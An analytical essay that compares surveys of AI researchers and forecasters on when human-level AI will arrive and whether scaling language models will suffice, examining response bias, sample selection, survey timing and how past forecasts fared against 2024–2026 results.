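When 15% of the researchers invited to a survey respond, the result is off by 85% of the difference between those who responded and those who didn't. Suppose ESPAI's respondents gave HLMI an average chance of 50% by 2047, and the researchers who didn't respond would have given it 40%. The average for everyone invited would then be 41.5%, which is 8.5 points below the survey's result. If the two groups think alike, even a very low response rate doesn't bias the result.

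A survey team can make the groups more alike by hiding the subject. Grace and colleagues described their survey only as being about "the future of AI progress", so a researcher with strong opinions about AGI had little more reason to open the link than one with none. Money also helps, because it gives people who don't care about the subject a reason to take part. The team tested payment by offering 5% of the list $50 for the survey, which took a median of 16 minutes, and offering another 5% nothing. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone.

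Neither precaution works completely. The emails linked to earlier rounds of ESPAI and named some of the researchers behind it, so recipients could find out what the survey was about. Fifty dollars also means more to a student than to a senior scientist at a technology company. The team looked up 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents in public sources and found that people working in industry were 61% as common among the respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person on the list.

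AAAI's respondents chose whether to take the survey and which topics to answer questions about. In ESPAI, most people received randomly assigned questions, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Self-selection is therefore a more serious concern for AAAI's 76% figure than for ESPAI's 2047 date.

### AAAI authors in ESPAI

ESPAI allows a partial test of the population explanation, because its 2023 list included authors from AAAI's own conference. The 2022 round had covered only NeurIPS and ICML, and it included only a random half of their authors because the team was sharing the addresses with another survey. Grace and colleagues checked whether adding four venues had changed the results. Of the 3,270 people who opened the 2023 survey, 1,895 had published at NeurIPS or ICML and 1,375 only at the added venues.

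| Milestone | Difference between the two groups' 50% dates |
|---|---|
| HLMI | 0.25 years |
| FAOL | 6.3 years |
| Beating professional testers at all Atari games | 4.5 years |
| Telephone banking | 1.3 years |
| Each of the 34 other tasks and occupations | Less than seven months |

The three-month difference in the HLMI date is negligible, and 6.3 years is small for a milestone that respondents placed 93 years away. Adding the new venues therefore can't explain why the HLMI date moved thirteen years earlier between the two rounds. The result is also evidence that AAAI's part of the field doesn't expect AGI much later than everyone else.

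The comparison doesn't rule the idea out, because it pools AAAI authors with those from ICLR, IJCAI and the journal. Suppose AAAI authors made up 40% of the added group and expected HLMI ten years later than the NeurIPS and ICML authors did. The other 60% would have to expect it almost seven years earlier than the NeurIPS and ICML authors did for the pooled difference to be near zero. That is possible, but it would be quite a coincidence.

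A bigger limitation is that people who publish at the AAAI conference are not the same group as those who answered the AAAI survey. A doctoral student in computer vision may publish one paper there and have no other connection to the society, while a professor who has been a member for thirty years may have published nothing there in 2022. The two groups surely overlap, but nobody has measured by how much.

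ESPAI asked AAAI authors about dates but not scaling. They could have less faith in scaling than their colleagues and still give the same dates, if they expect more from new ideas.

### Region, seniority and employer

The clearest difference within ESPAI is regional. Respondents who took their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents did. In the 2016 and 2022 rounds, people educated in Asia also gave earlier dates than those educated in North America, so the difference is unlikely to be an accident of one sample.

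Could region explain the contrast with AAAI? About 39% of the ESPAI respondents in the regional comparison had studied in Asia, while 20% of AAAI's respondents were from Asia. If ESPAI had had AAAI's mix, its HLMI date would have been later by roughly

(0.39 − 0.20) × 11 ≈ 2 years

Even this is probably too high. Many researchers in North America took their first degree in Asia, so the two samples may be more alike than the percentages suggest.

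Grace and colleagues found no significant effect of citation count or time in the field on HLMI dates. Their charts divide 229 people by citations and 208 by time in the field, with four groups in each case, and the smallest group has 36 members. Individual forecasts vary so much that only a large difference would show up in groups of this size. The results make it unlikely that veterans and newcomers have very different forecasts, but the analysis could have missed a gap of several years.

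The shortage of industry researchers would matter if they expected HLMI much sooner than academics do. The team tested whether the characteristics it had looked up, including employer, were associated with respondents' views on HLMI. Most showed no significant association, and the only exceptions it mentions are gender, which affected views on outcomes, and education in Asia. Even a large difference between industry and academia would change the overall date only slightly. Suppose a quarter of the non-respondents worked in industry, which would put the share among respondents at about 15%. If industry researchers expected HLMI ten years earlier, representing them fully would bring the overall date forward by less than a year.

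### Do academics and companies disagree about scaling?

Interviews in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) suggest a cultural divide between frontier AI companies and universities over the prospect of AI that automates AI research. People at the companies said that colleagues and leaders discussed the possibility openly. A doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers think about it, and another participant called skepticism "a cultural thing in academia". Academics attributed this attitude to decades of unfulfilled promises about AI and to peer review, which rewards criticism. If they are right, a survey whose respondents are two-thirds academics will collect more doubt than one conducted inside the companies. But we can't tell from the interviews how much more, and they weren't about whether scaling leads to AGI.

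AAAI hasn't broken down its 76% by sector, so the NLP Metasurvey is the best available substitute. Michael and colleagues calculated how strongly each answer correlated with respondents' sector, gender, location and other characteristics. No correlation was stronger than 0.25. The ten strongest don't include any for the scaling statement, with which 17% agreed. The tenth is 0.19, so the correlation between agreeing with that statement and working in industry is at most about 0.19.

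A rough formula turns this limit into percentages. If p is the share of all respondents who agree, s is the share who work in industry and ρ is the correlation, then

gap ≈ ρ × √(p(1 − p)) / √(s(1 − s))

With p at 17%, s at 22% and ρ at 0.19, the largest possible gap is about 17 percentage points, with about 30% agreement in industry and 13% elsewhere. Even then, about 70% of the industry respondents would have rejected the scaling statement. The formula treats answers as yes or no, but it seems close enough. For the statement that private firms have too much influence, it gives a gap of 26 points, and the actual gap between academia and industry was 24.

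This is good evidence that doubt about scaling extended beyond universities in 2022. It is weaker evidence about the leading AI companies, because the industry group had only about 70 people and 62% of them described their jobs as publication-oriented. Researchers at a company committed to scaling might well answer differently from those at a company that publishes papers on machine translation.

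Location may matter more than employer. In the same survey, 61% of respondents in the United States thought that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, compared with 31% in Europe. Respondents who thought so were also more likely to believe in scaling. The sample had too many Americans, so a more representative one might have shown even more doubt about scaling, though including the missing Asian researchers could have shifted the result in either direction.

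*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a preprint of a study first published in 2016, reports an older survey that also compared groups. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups of experts which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, as they defined it, and let them choose more than one. Cognitive science came first with 47.9%, ahead of artificial neural networks (39.6%), faster hardware (37.3%) and large datasets (35.5%), and 32.5% chose methods that were still completely unknown.

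The groups differed significantly on only one approach, whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain's structure in software. In the group with a special interest in AGI, 46% chose it, while none of the respondents from a list of 100 leading AI researchers did. The question was about which approaches would contribute, so someone could choose neural networks without thinking them sufficient.

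*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) separates academics, industry professionals and AI safety researchers, but it asked when they would like AGI to arrive. Safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon", and industry professionals were more divided. The industry and safety groups were also small. The survey had 111 respondents, but its percentages fit a total of 86, which would mean 14 people from industry and 8 from AI safety.

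### Groups chosen for their interest, skill or views

Much larger differences appear when an organiser picks people for their interest in the subject. Before a summit on existential risk in February 2026, the organisers surveyed the attendees, leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields. Among the 59 who agreed to make their answers public, the median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and the middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036. The survey defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, including physical jobs, more cheaply than human workers.

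This is 14 years earlier than ESPAI's date for HLMI, but ESPAI's respondents answered more than two years before the summit survey and had to consider every task. LEAP's experts answered only two or three months after the summit survey. Their median year for AGI, assuming it came before 2100, was 2050, while the latest date any of the 59 safety leaders gave was 2045.

Differences in definition can't easily explain this 17-year gap. LEAP's definition of AGI is stricter in some ways, but it excludes physical work, and several of the safety leaders said that physical jobs had pushed their own dates later.

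Selection is a more likely reason. People who expect AGI within ten years have a much stronger motive to work on AI safety than people who think it is a century away. Safety leaders will therefore give early dates in a survey even if AI researchers as a whole expect late ones. The leaders may still be right, since they may have thought about the question harder than most. But their agreement is weak evidence, because expecting AGI soon is partly why they were all at the same summit.

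LEAP chose its 60 superforecasters for their results in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. LEAP's more than 330 experts include economists and policy specialists as well as computer scientists and people from the AI industry, so they are a broader group than the authors ESPAI surveyed.

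In the panel's eighth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute found only small differences between the two groups.

| Forecast | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists | 80% | 80% |
| Year in which this happens, if it does | 2050 | 2047 |
| Year by which AI has an even chance of succeeding 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2028 |

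The superforecasters give slightly earlier dates than the experts for both questions, but they rate AI's likely impact by 2040 slightly lower. Panelists rated that impact on a scale where 7 is comparable to credit cards, 8 to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among people who took part in both the first and eighth waves, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. So two groups that the institute recruited for quite different reasons gave similar answers, although they belong to the same panel and may have read the same background material.

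The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) went further and chose people by their view on the pathway question. For *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, it mainly interviewed experts who think that scaling up language models will be enough for AGI. The institute wanted to study what might hold AGI back in the fairly near future, and it warns readers not to treat the results as the full range of expert opinion. Most of these interviewees would presumably have answered "likely" to AAAI's question.

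The report identifies eight limitations of current systems, including poor reliability and trouble with long tasks and messy real-world settings. Some interviewees thought AGI impossible without continual learning, which AAAI's panel also considered missing. Selecting people who believe in scaling changed the answer to whether it will work, but, more surprisingly, the problems they listed were fairly similar. This suggests that the two camps disagree less about what AI lacks than about whether more scaling will provide it.

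### How large the effect could be

Differences between ordinary groups of AI researchers seem to change forecast dates by a few years at most. Region and employer could together move ESPAI's date by about three years, and the change of venues could move it by a few months. Only groups selected for a strong interest in AGI give dates that differ by as much as ESPAI's thirteen-year shift, but few of ESPAI's respondents had thought a great deal about HLMI's timing.

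For doubt about scaling, the evidence allows a larger effect, because AAAI has published so little about who answered. Suppose sceptics were k times as likely as other people to answer the AGI questions. The true share of sceptics in the community would then be

(76 / k) / (76 / k + 24)

If this share holds for AI researchers in general, and half of them give HLMI at least an even chance by 2047, then at least the percentage in the last column of the table must hold both views.

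| How much more likely sceptics were to answer | True share of sceptics | Minimum share holding both views |
|---|---|---|
| No more likely | 76% | 26% |
| 1.6 times | 66% | 16% |
| 2 times | 61% | 11% |
| 3.2 times | 50% | 0% |

Grace and colleagues found the largest imbalance in ESPAI between industry and everyone else, a ratio of about 1.6. Opinions about AGI could easily have a stronger effect on who answers questions about it, especially when people choose their own topics, so a ratio of two would not be shocking. A ratio above three would mean that sceptics eagerly chose these questions while believers avoided them, and it's hard to see why people who expect AGI would be so reluctant to talk about it.

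So 76% is not a reliable estimate for AI researchers in general, but most of them probably do doubt scaling. AAAI asked respondents for their affiliation and region, so it could reduce the uncertainty without a new survey by publishing the answers on scaling separately for each group.

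## How survey dates line up with model releases

A researcher could have given ESPAI an optimistic date in October 2023, lost faith in scaling over the next year, and then told AAAI that it was unlikely to produce AGI. Both answers would have been reasonable when given, and the researcher need not have held both views at once. To check this explanation, we need to know what AI could do when each team collected its answers, which was sometimes long before the results came out.

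### What respondents had seen

| Fieldwork | Survey | Notable AI systems released beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | ESPAI, first round | AlphaGo, which beat a champion Go player |
| May to June 2022 | NLP Metasurvey | GPT-3 (2020), PaLM (April 2022) |
| 12 June to 3 August 2022 | ESPAI, second round | The same |
| 5 to 24 October 2023 | ESPAI, third round | ChatGPT (November 2022), GPT-4 (March 2023) |
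| Some time between summer 2024 and early 2025 | AAAI survey | Possibly OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model (September 2024) |
| December 2024 | ESPAI, fourth round | o1 |
| Summer 2025 | LEAP, first wave | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025), OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) |
| 20 April to 11 May 2026 | LEAP, eighth wave | GPT-5 (August 2025), a preview of Anthropic's Mythos (April 2026) |

ESPAI's fourth round has had much less attention than the third. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 with almost identical questions, according to its *FAQ*, and Todd dates this round to December. It published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with a subtitle that ends "sooner than we thought".

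Surveys are not always published in the order they were conducted. Grace and colleagues published their journal article on the 2023 round in October 2025, seven months after the AAAI report, although their respondents had answered first. A University College London survey of 4,260 researchers made the news in April 2025, but Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) noted that the answers dated from the previous summer, before reasoning models were released.

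The AAAI survey is the hardest one to put a date on. Rossi's introduction to AAAI's report describes the survey but doesn't say when it ran. Her panel began work in summer 2024 and chose the survey's topics, so the survey must have gone out some time after that. Smith's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) says that Rossi had announced the finished AAAI report at the society's annual conference by early March 2025, so the answers were in by then.

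Someone who answered the survey in August 2024 had probably never used a reasoning model, while someone who answered in February 2025 could have tried several. The panel knew about these models, since its chapter on reasoning cites DeepSeek's January 2025 paper, but that doesn't show when the respondents answered.

The AAAI survey also took place when many people thought scaling had stalled. Live Science's article on the survey said that recent models seemed to stagnate, and some respondents pointed out that OpenAI's rumoured GPT-5 had not appeared. Russell thought the gains from scaling had been "incremental and expensive" since soon after GPT-4. GPT-5 came out five months after the report, and AI has progressed considerably since then. The survey may therefore have been taken when researchers' confidence in scaling was unusually low.

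If a loss of confidence explained the whole conflict, researchers' dates for AGI should have moved later at about the same time. ESPAI's fourth round is the best available test because it took place within months of the AAAI survey, or even during it. The phrase "sooner than we thought" suggests that dates had not moved later, which is evidence against the idea that researchers had become pessimistic about AI in general. That evidence is limited, because AI Impacts' short summary doesn't include the new HLMI year.

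The earlier surveys also count against the timing explanation. The NLP Metasurvey and ESPAI's second round overlapped in June 2022, so researchers were expressing doubt about scaling in the same summer that the expected date was 2060. By the winter of 2024–25, the expected date was much earlier, and most of AAAI's respondents still doubted scaling. The NLP Metasurvey's 83% and AAAI's 76% can't be compared because the questions differed too much. But a clear majority gave the sceptical answer both before ChatGPT and two years after it, so the expected date seems to have moved without doubt about scaling collapsing.

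### How far the dates moved

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Years until then | 45 | 37 | 24 |
| Year with a 50% chance of FAOL | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Years until then | 120 | 142 | 93 |
| Share who thought progress in their area had sped up | 67% | 56% | 60% |

Between 2016 and 2022, before ChatGPT, the expected wait for HLMI shortened by about eight years, contrary to the joke that AGI is always the same number of years away. Nearly all of that was time passing, because the forecast date moved only one year earlier. The forecast date for FAOL moved later by more years than had passed, so the expected wait grew.

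Sampling error is very unlikely to explain the drop after 2022. Grace and colleagues tested the drop among respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, using a method that discards the most extreme answers. If opinion had not changed, a difference as large as the one for HLMI would appear in about 1 in 10,000 surveys, and a difference as large as the one for FAOL in about 1 in 200. The 2023 survey also covered more venues, but authors from the old and new venues gave almost the same HLMI dates.

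Dates for individual tasks moved much less. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 rounds, 21 had their dates move earlier and 11 had them move later. If each date had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in nine, so the count alone is not strong evidence of a general shift toward earlier dates. The average change is more convincing, at 1.0 years earlier with a standard error of 0.18 years.

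The one-year shift for tasks is hard to compare with the thirteen-year shift for HLMI because respondents expected most tasks within ten years, and a milestone eight years away can't move thirteen years closer. The HLMI curve is also flat, so a small change in probability moves its dates a long way. After 2047, the 2023 curve takes another 63 years to rise 30 percentage points, or about half a point a year, though it rises faster at first. A change of only about ten points in the average probability may therefore have moved the 50% date by thirteen years. The FAOL curve is even flatter, so its 48-year drop doesn't mean that opinion about FAOL changed almost four times as much as opinion about HLMI.

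By contrast, 15 of 18 tasks that ESPAI had asked about in 2016 had later dates in the newer surveys, and only three had earlier ones. Surgeon, truck driver and retail salesperson, three of the four occupations, also had later dates. Respondents expected machines to be able to do the fourth job, AI researcher, sooner than respondents had in 2016.

Part of this comes from the survey's design. Grace and colleagues kept every task from 2016 on the list, even those they thought AI could already do. If respondents in 2016 expected AI to manage a task by 2021, a respondent in 2023 who thought AI still couldn't do it had to choose a date after 2023, so the forecast moved later whatever they thought about the pace of AI. The claim of a steady trend still doesn't hold, because either AI had missed some of the dates from 2016 or researchers hadn't noticed that it had met them.

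### Why one jump is weak evidence of a trend

ESPAI's published HLMI date changed by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved thirteen years earlier in the fourteen months before the 2023 survey. A straight line from 2016 to 2023 would wrongly suggest that the date moved two years earlier every year.

Extending the recent drop gives an absurd result. The forecast date moved thirteen years earlier in fourteen months, or about eleven years per year, and each year that passes brings the date another year closer. At that rate, the remaining 24 years would have shrunk to zero in two years, and researchers surveyed in late 2025 would have thought HLMI as likely as not to exist already. LEAP's panel was far from that view in spring 2026.

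A one-time correction fits the numbers better, in which researchers who had underestimated language models changed their forecasts after seeing ChatGPT and GPT-4 and had no reason to change them further unless AI surprised them again. Grace and colleagues point out that the same year brought two widely publicised open letters on AI safety and the first serious moves towards regulation. They did not ask why people's dates had changed, so nobody can separate the effect of the models from that of the publicity.

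Other answers in the survey hardly changed. The share of researchers who thought progress had been faster in the second half of their careers rose from 56% to 60%, still below the 67% of 2016. This measure is blunt, since one extraordinary year is a small part of a ten- or twenty-year career. More surprisingly, respondents were no more inclined to expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave the argument for one an "even chance" of being broadly correct. Researchers seem to expect HLMI sooner without having changed their view of what would follow it.

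Forecasts from outside the surveys support the jump but not a steady trend. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters who follow AI closely, gave a considerably earlier date for AGI than it had in 2022, according to 80,000 Hours. This is a useful check on the surveys because it doesn't depend on who publishes at AI conferences. But the Metaculus date for AGI moved two years later between February 2025 and February 2026, while AI was improving quickly, which can happen when forecasters had expected even more progress.

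The second premise, that surveys find earlier dates for AGI, is true of the shift between 2022 and 2023, and the fourth round of ESPAI probably continues that shift. It is less accurate for the whole decade.

### Asking the same people twice

Each round of ESPAI draws a new sample, so some of the change between rounds could come from differences in who answered. LEAP avoids this problem by surveying the same panel again. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists in summer 2025, and again about nine months later, to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technological importance.

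Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose by 0.20 points, the superforecasters' by 0.39 and the public's by 0.07. About 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than a point and 11% moved down by more than a point. Many experts became surer of a middle position, and the share who considered AI most likely to be comparable to electricity grew from 38% to 53%.

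This is good evidence of a modest upward shift because the same people answered the same question about the same target year, which is not the case in ESPAI. But panelists who completed both waves may differ from those who dropped out or skipped one. The 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both were roughly two-thirds of those the institute had recruited.

The question the institute repeated was also about impact, not dates, although it titled its post *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Someone could raise their score because they expect AGI sooner, or because they now think AI will matter more even without AGI. The panel's AGI date of 2050 came from a new question, so there is no earlier answer to compare it with. The institute can fix this by asking the new question again before the panel ends in 2028.

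### Doubt about scaling has no baseline

TechSpot wrote that the AAAI survey revealed "a growing skepticism" about scaling, but AAAI had never asked the question before, so its result can't show whether doubt had grown. The share of doubters was higher in the earlier NLP Metasurvey, at 83% compared with AAAI's 76%, but the two surveys asked such different questions that these figures don't show a decline either.

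TechSpot may still have been right that doubt was growing, but the evidence for that is the widespread talk of a plateau that winter, not the survey. It would be strange if none of that talk had affected researchers. Reasoning models were also arriving in those months and could have pushed opinion the other way. TechSpot mentions them as a way to improve performance without massive scaling, and quotes Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who thought the approach "unlikely to be a silver bullet".

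AAAI has followed up its report with discussion instead of a second survey. In December 2025, members of the report team began a series of video panels on selected chapters, starting with the one on AGI. In May 2026, AAAI's executive director, Meredith Ellison, told the trade magazine Association Adviser that the report was unfinished and that AAAI planned to add chapters in the coming months. In that interview, *Collaborative AI Conversations*, she described the survey as a way to include the wider community but did not mention repeating it. A repeat survey would be most useful if respondents also said what they counted as a current approach.

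In the newest survey of AI researchers, more than half of those questioned favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). A researcher could want that because AGI seems close or because current AI already does harm, so the result doesn't show what researchers think about scaling or when they expect AGI.

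### Forecasts and what happened next

For some of the surveys' shorter-term forecasts, the predicted date has already passed or AI has reached the milestone early. The ESPAI dates in the table are again for a 50% chance of reaching the milestone.

| Milestone | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Writing simple Python code | ESPAI 2022: around 2027; ESPAI 2023: 2025 | AI could do it by 2024, and perhaps by 2023 |
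| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | ESPAI 2024: about 2054 | 2026 |
| Solving a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially helping to | LEAP experts, 2025: 60% chance by 2040 | 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | LEAP experts, 2025: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

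The Millennium Prize Problems are seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000 as the most important unsolved ones in mathematics. People had solved only one when Murphy and colleagues published LEAP's first report in November 2025. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved another, on the equations that describe how fluids flow, in September 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of a third, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, 2026). The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Lean is a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. LEAP's question allowed for AI that only helped, so the proof counts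 even though Alpöge guided the work.

A forecast of 60% by 2040 isn't wrong just because the event happens in 2026, but the median expert should have thought a solution within a year or so quite unlikely, since a 60% chance spread evenly over fifteen years is about 6% a year. A quarter of the experts gave a chance above 81%, or at least 10% a year, while another quarter gave less than 30%, or under 2.5% a year. Todd, who sits on the panel, had put the chance by the end of 2027 at 7% and calls that estimate "woefully off".

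ESPAI's respondents were further out, with a forecast for solving a famous mathematical problem that was 28 years too late. Their date was also later than 2047, the previous round's date for HLMI. The two dates are consistent, because HLMI only has to beat human workers, and no human had solved these problems. But AI solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations before it reached HLMI, which also covers tasks such as wiring a house. The 28-year error on one task therefore doesn't mean that the HLMI date is also 28 years too late.

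LEAP's forecasts about software tasks have been more accurate so far. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. When LEAP's eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

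On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added the Mythos preview, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The measured horizon had risen most of the way to the experts' year-end forecast in under three weeks, though some of the jump reflects when METR published its measurement. Todd expected about six hours by the end of 2026 and in October considered that forecast on track.

The panel's longer forecast is harder to defend. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030. Growth from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December means doubling about every seven months. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes only one and a quarter more doublings, so reaching eight hours in mid-2030 would mean almost three years per doubling. The experts seem to have expected fast progress until the end of 2026 and then a sharp slowdown. They may have had reasons, such as a shortage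 of computing power, and the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. But if the horizon had kept doubling every seven months from the Mythos preview, it would reach eight hours in early 2027.

Not all forecasts were too slow. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed a survey whose respondents mostly worked on AI, were early in their careers and expected HLMI soon, half of them by 2030. Their median forecasts for AI's 2025 scores on tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now. The clearest misses are in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and AI has improved fastest. Forecasts for robotics or household tasks might show quite a different pattern.

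Still, forecasters have mostly underestimated progress on technical tests. Before LEAP's panelists had made any forecasts that could be checked, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Researchers who know that their field has underestimated progress have a reason to move their own dates earlier, even if they learn nothing new about how AGI will come about.

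### What the proofs mean for doubts about scaling

AAAI's respondents doubted that scaling would produce AGI, and even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not amount to AGI. Sceptics who thought language models would never learn continually or handle the physical world could still have expected them to become brilliant mathematicians, so the events of 2026 give them little reason to change their minds. Those events are much harder to reconcile with doubts based on the models' weak reasoning, or on the belief that AI can only recombine what people already know. Todd admits to expecting a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and "genuinely novel insights".

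The size of the change depends on how much more likely the proofs were if scaling is enough than if it isn't. In terms of odds,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the proofs if scaling is enough ÷ chance of the proofs if it isn't)

Someone who gave scaling a 20% chance of being enough (odds of 1 to 4) should move to 33% (2 to 4) if they think AI was twice as likely to find the proofs in a world where scaling is enough. They would still call scaling "unlikely" to be enough and still count among AAAI's sceptics. They would reach 50% only if they thought the proofs were four times as likely. If they think the proofs were equally likely either way, they should stay at 20%.

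Believers in scaling can reply that sceptics rarely predicted this. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, forecast rapid progress in mathematics, and Marcus dismissed the idea as "pure fantasy". That should count against Marcus's judgment of how fast AI is progressing. It counts less clearly against his support for hybrid systems, because the systems behind recent mathematical results are not just larger versions of GPT-3, and Lean, which checked the Riemann proof, is a symbolic system.

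Researchers can revise their dates for AGI more easily than their doubts about scaling. Someone who expected a solution to a Millennium Prize Problem around 2054 and saw one in 2026 has learned that their sense of AI's pace was badly wrong, whatever route they think leads to AGI. No published survey yet shows how many researchers have reached that conclusion. ESPAI's latest answers are from December 2024, AAAI's are about as old, and LEAP's panel gave its date of 2050 in spring 2026, before the results on fluid flow and the Riemann hypothesis.
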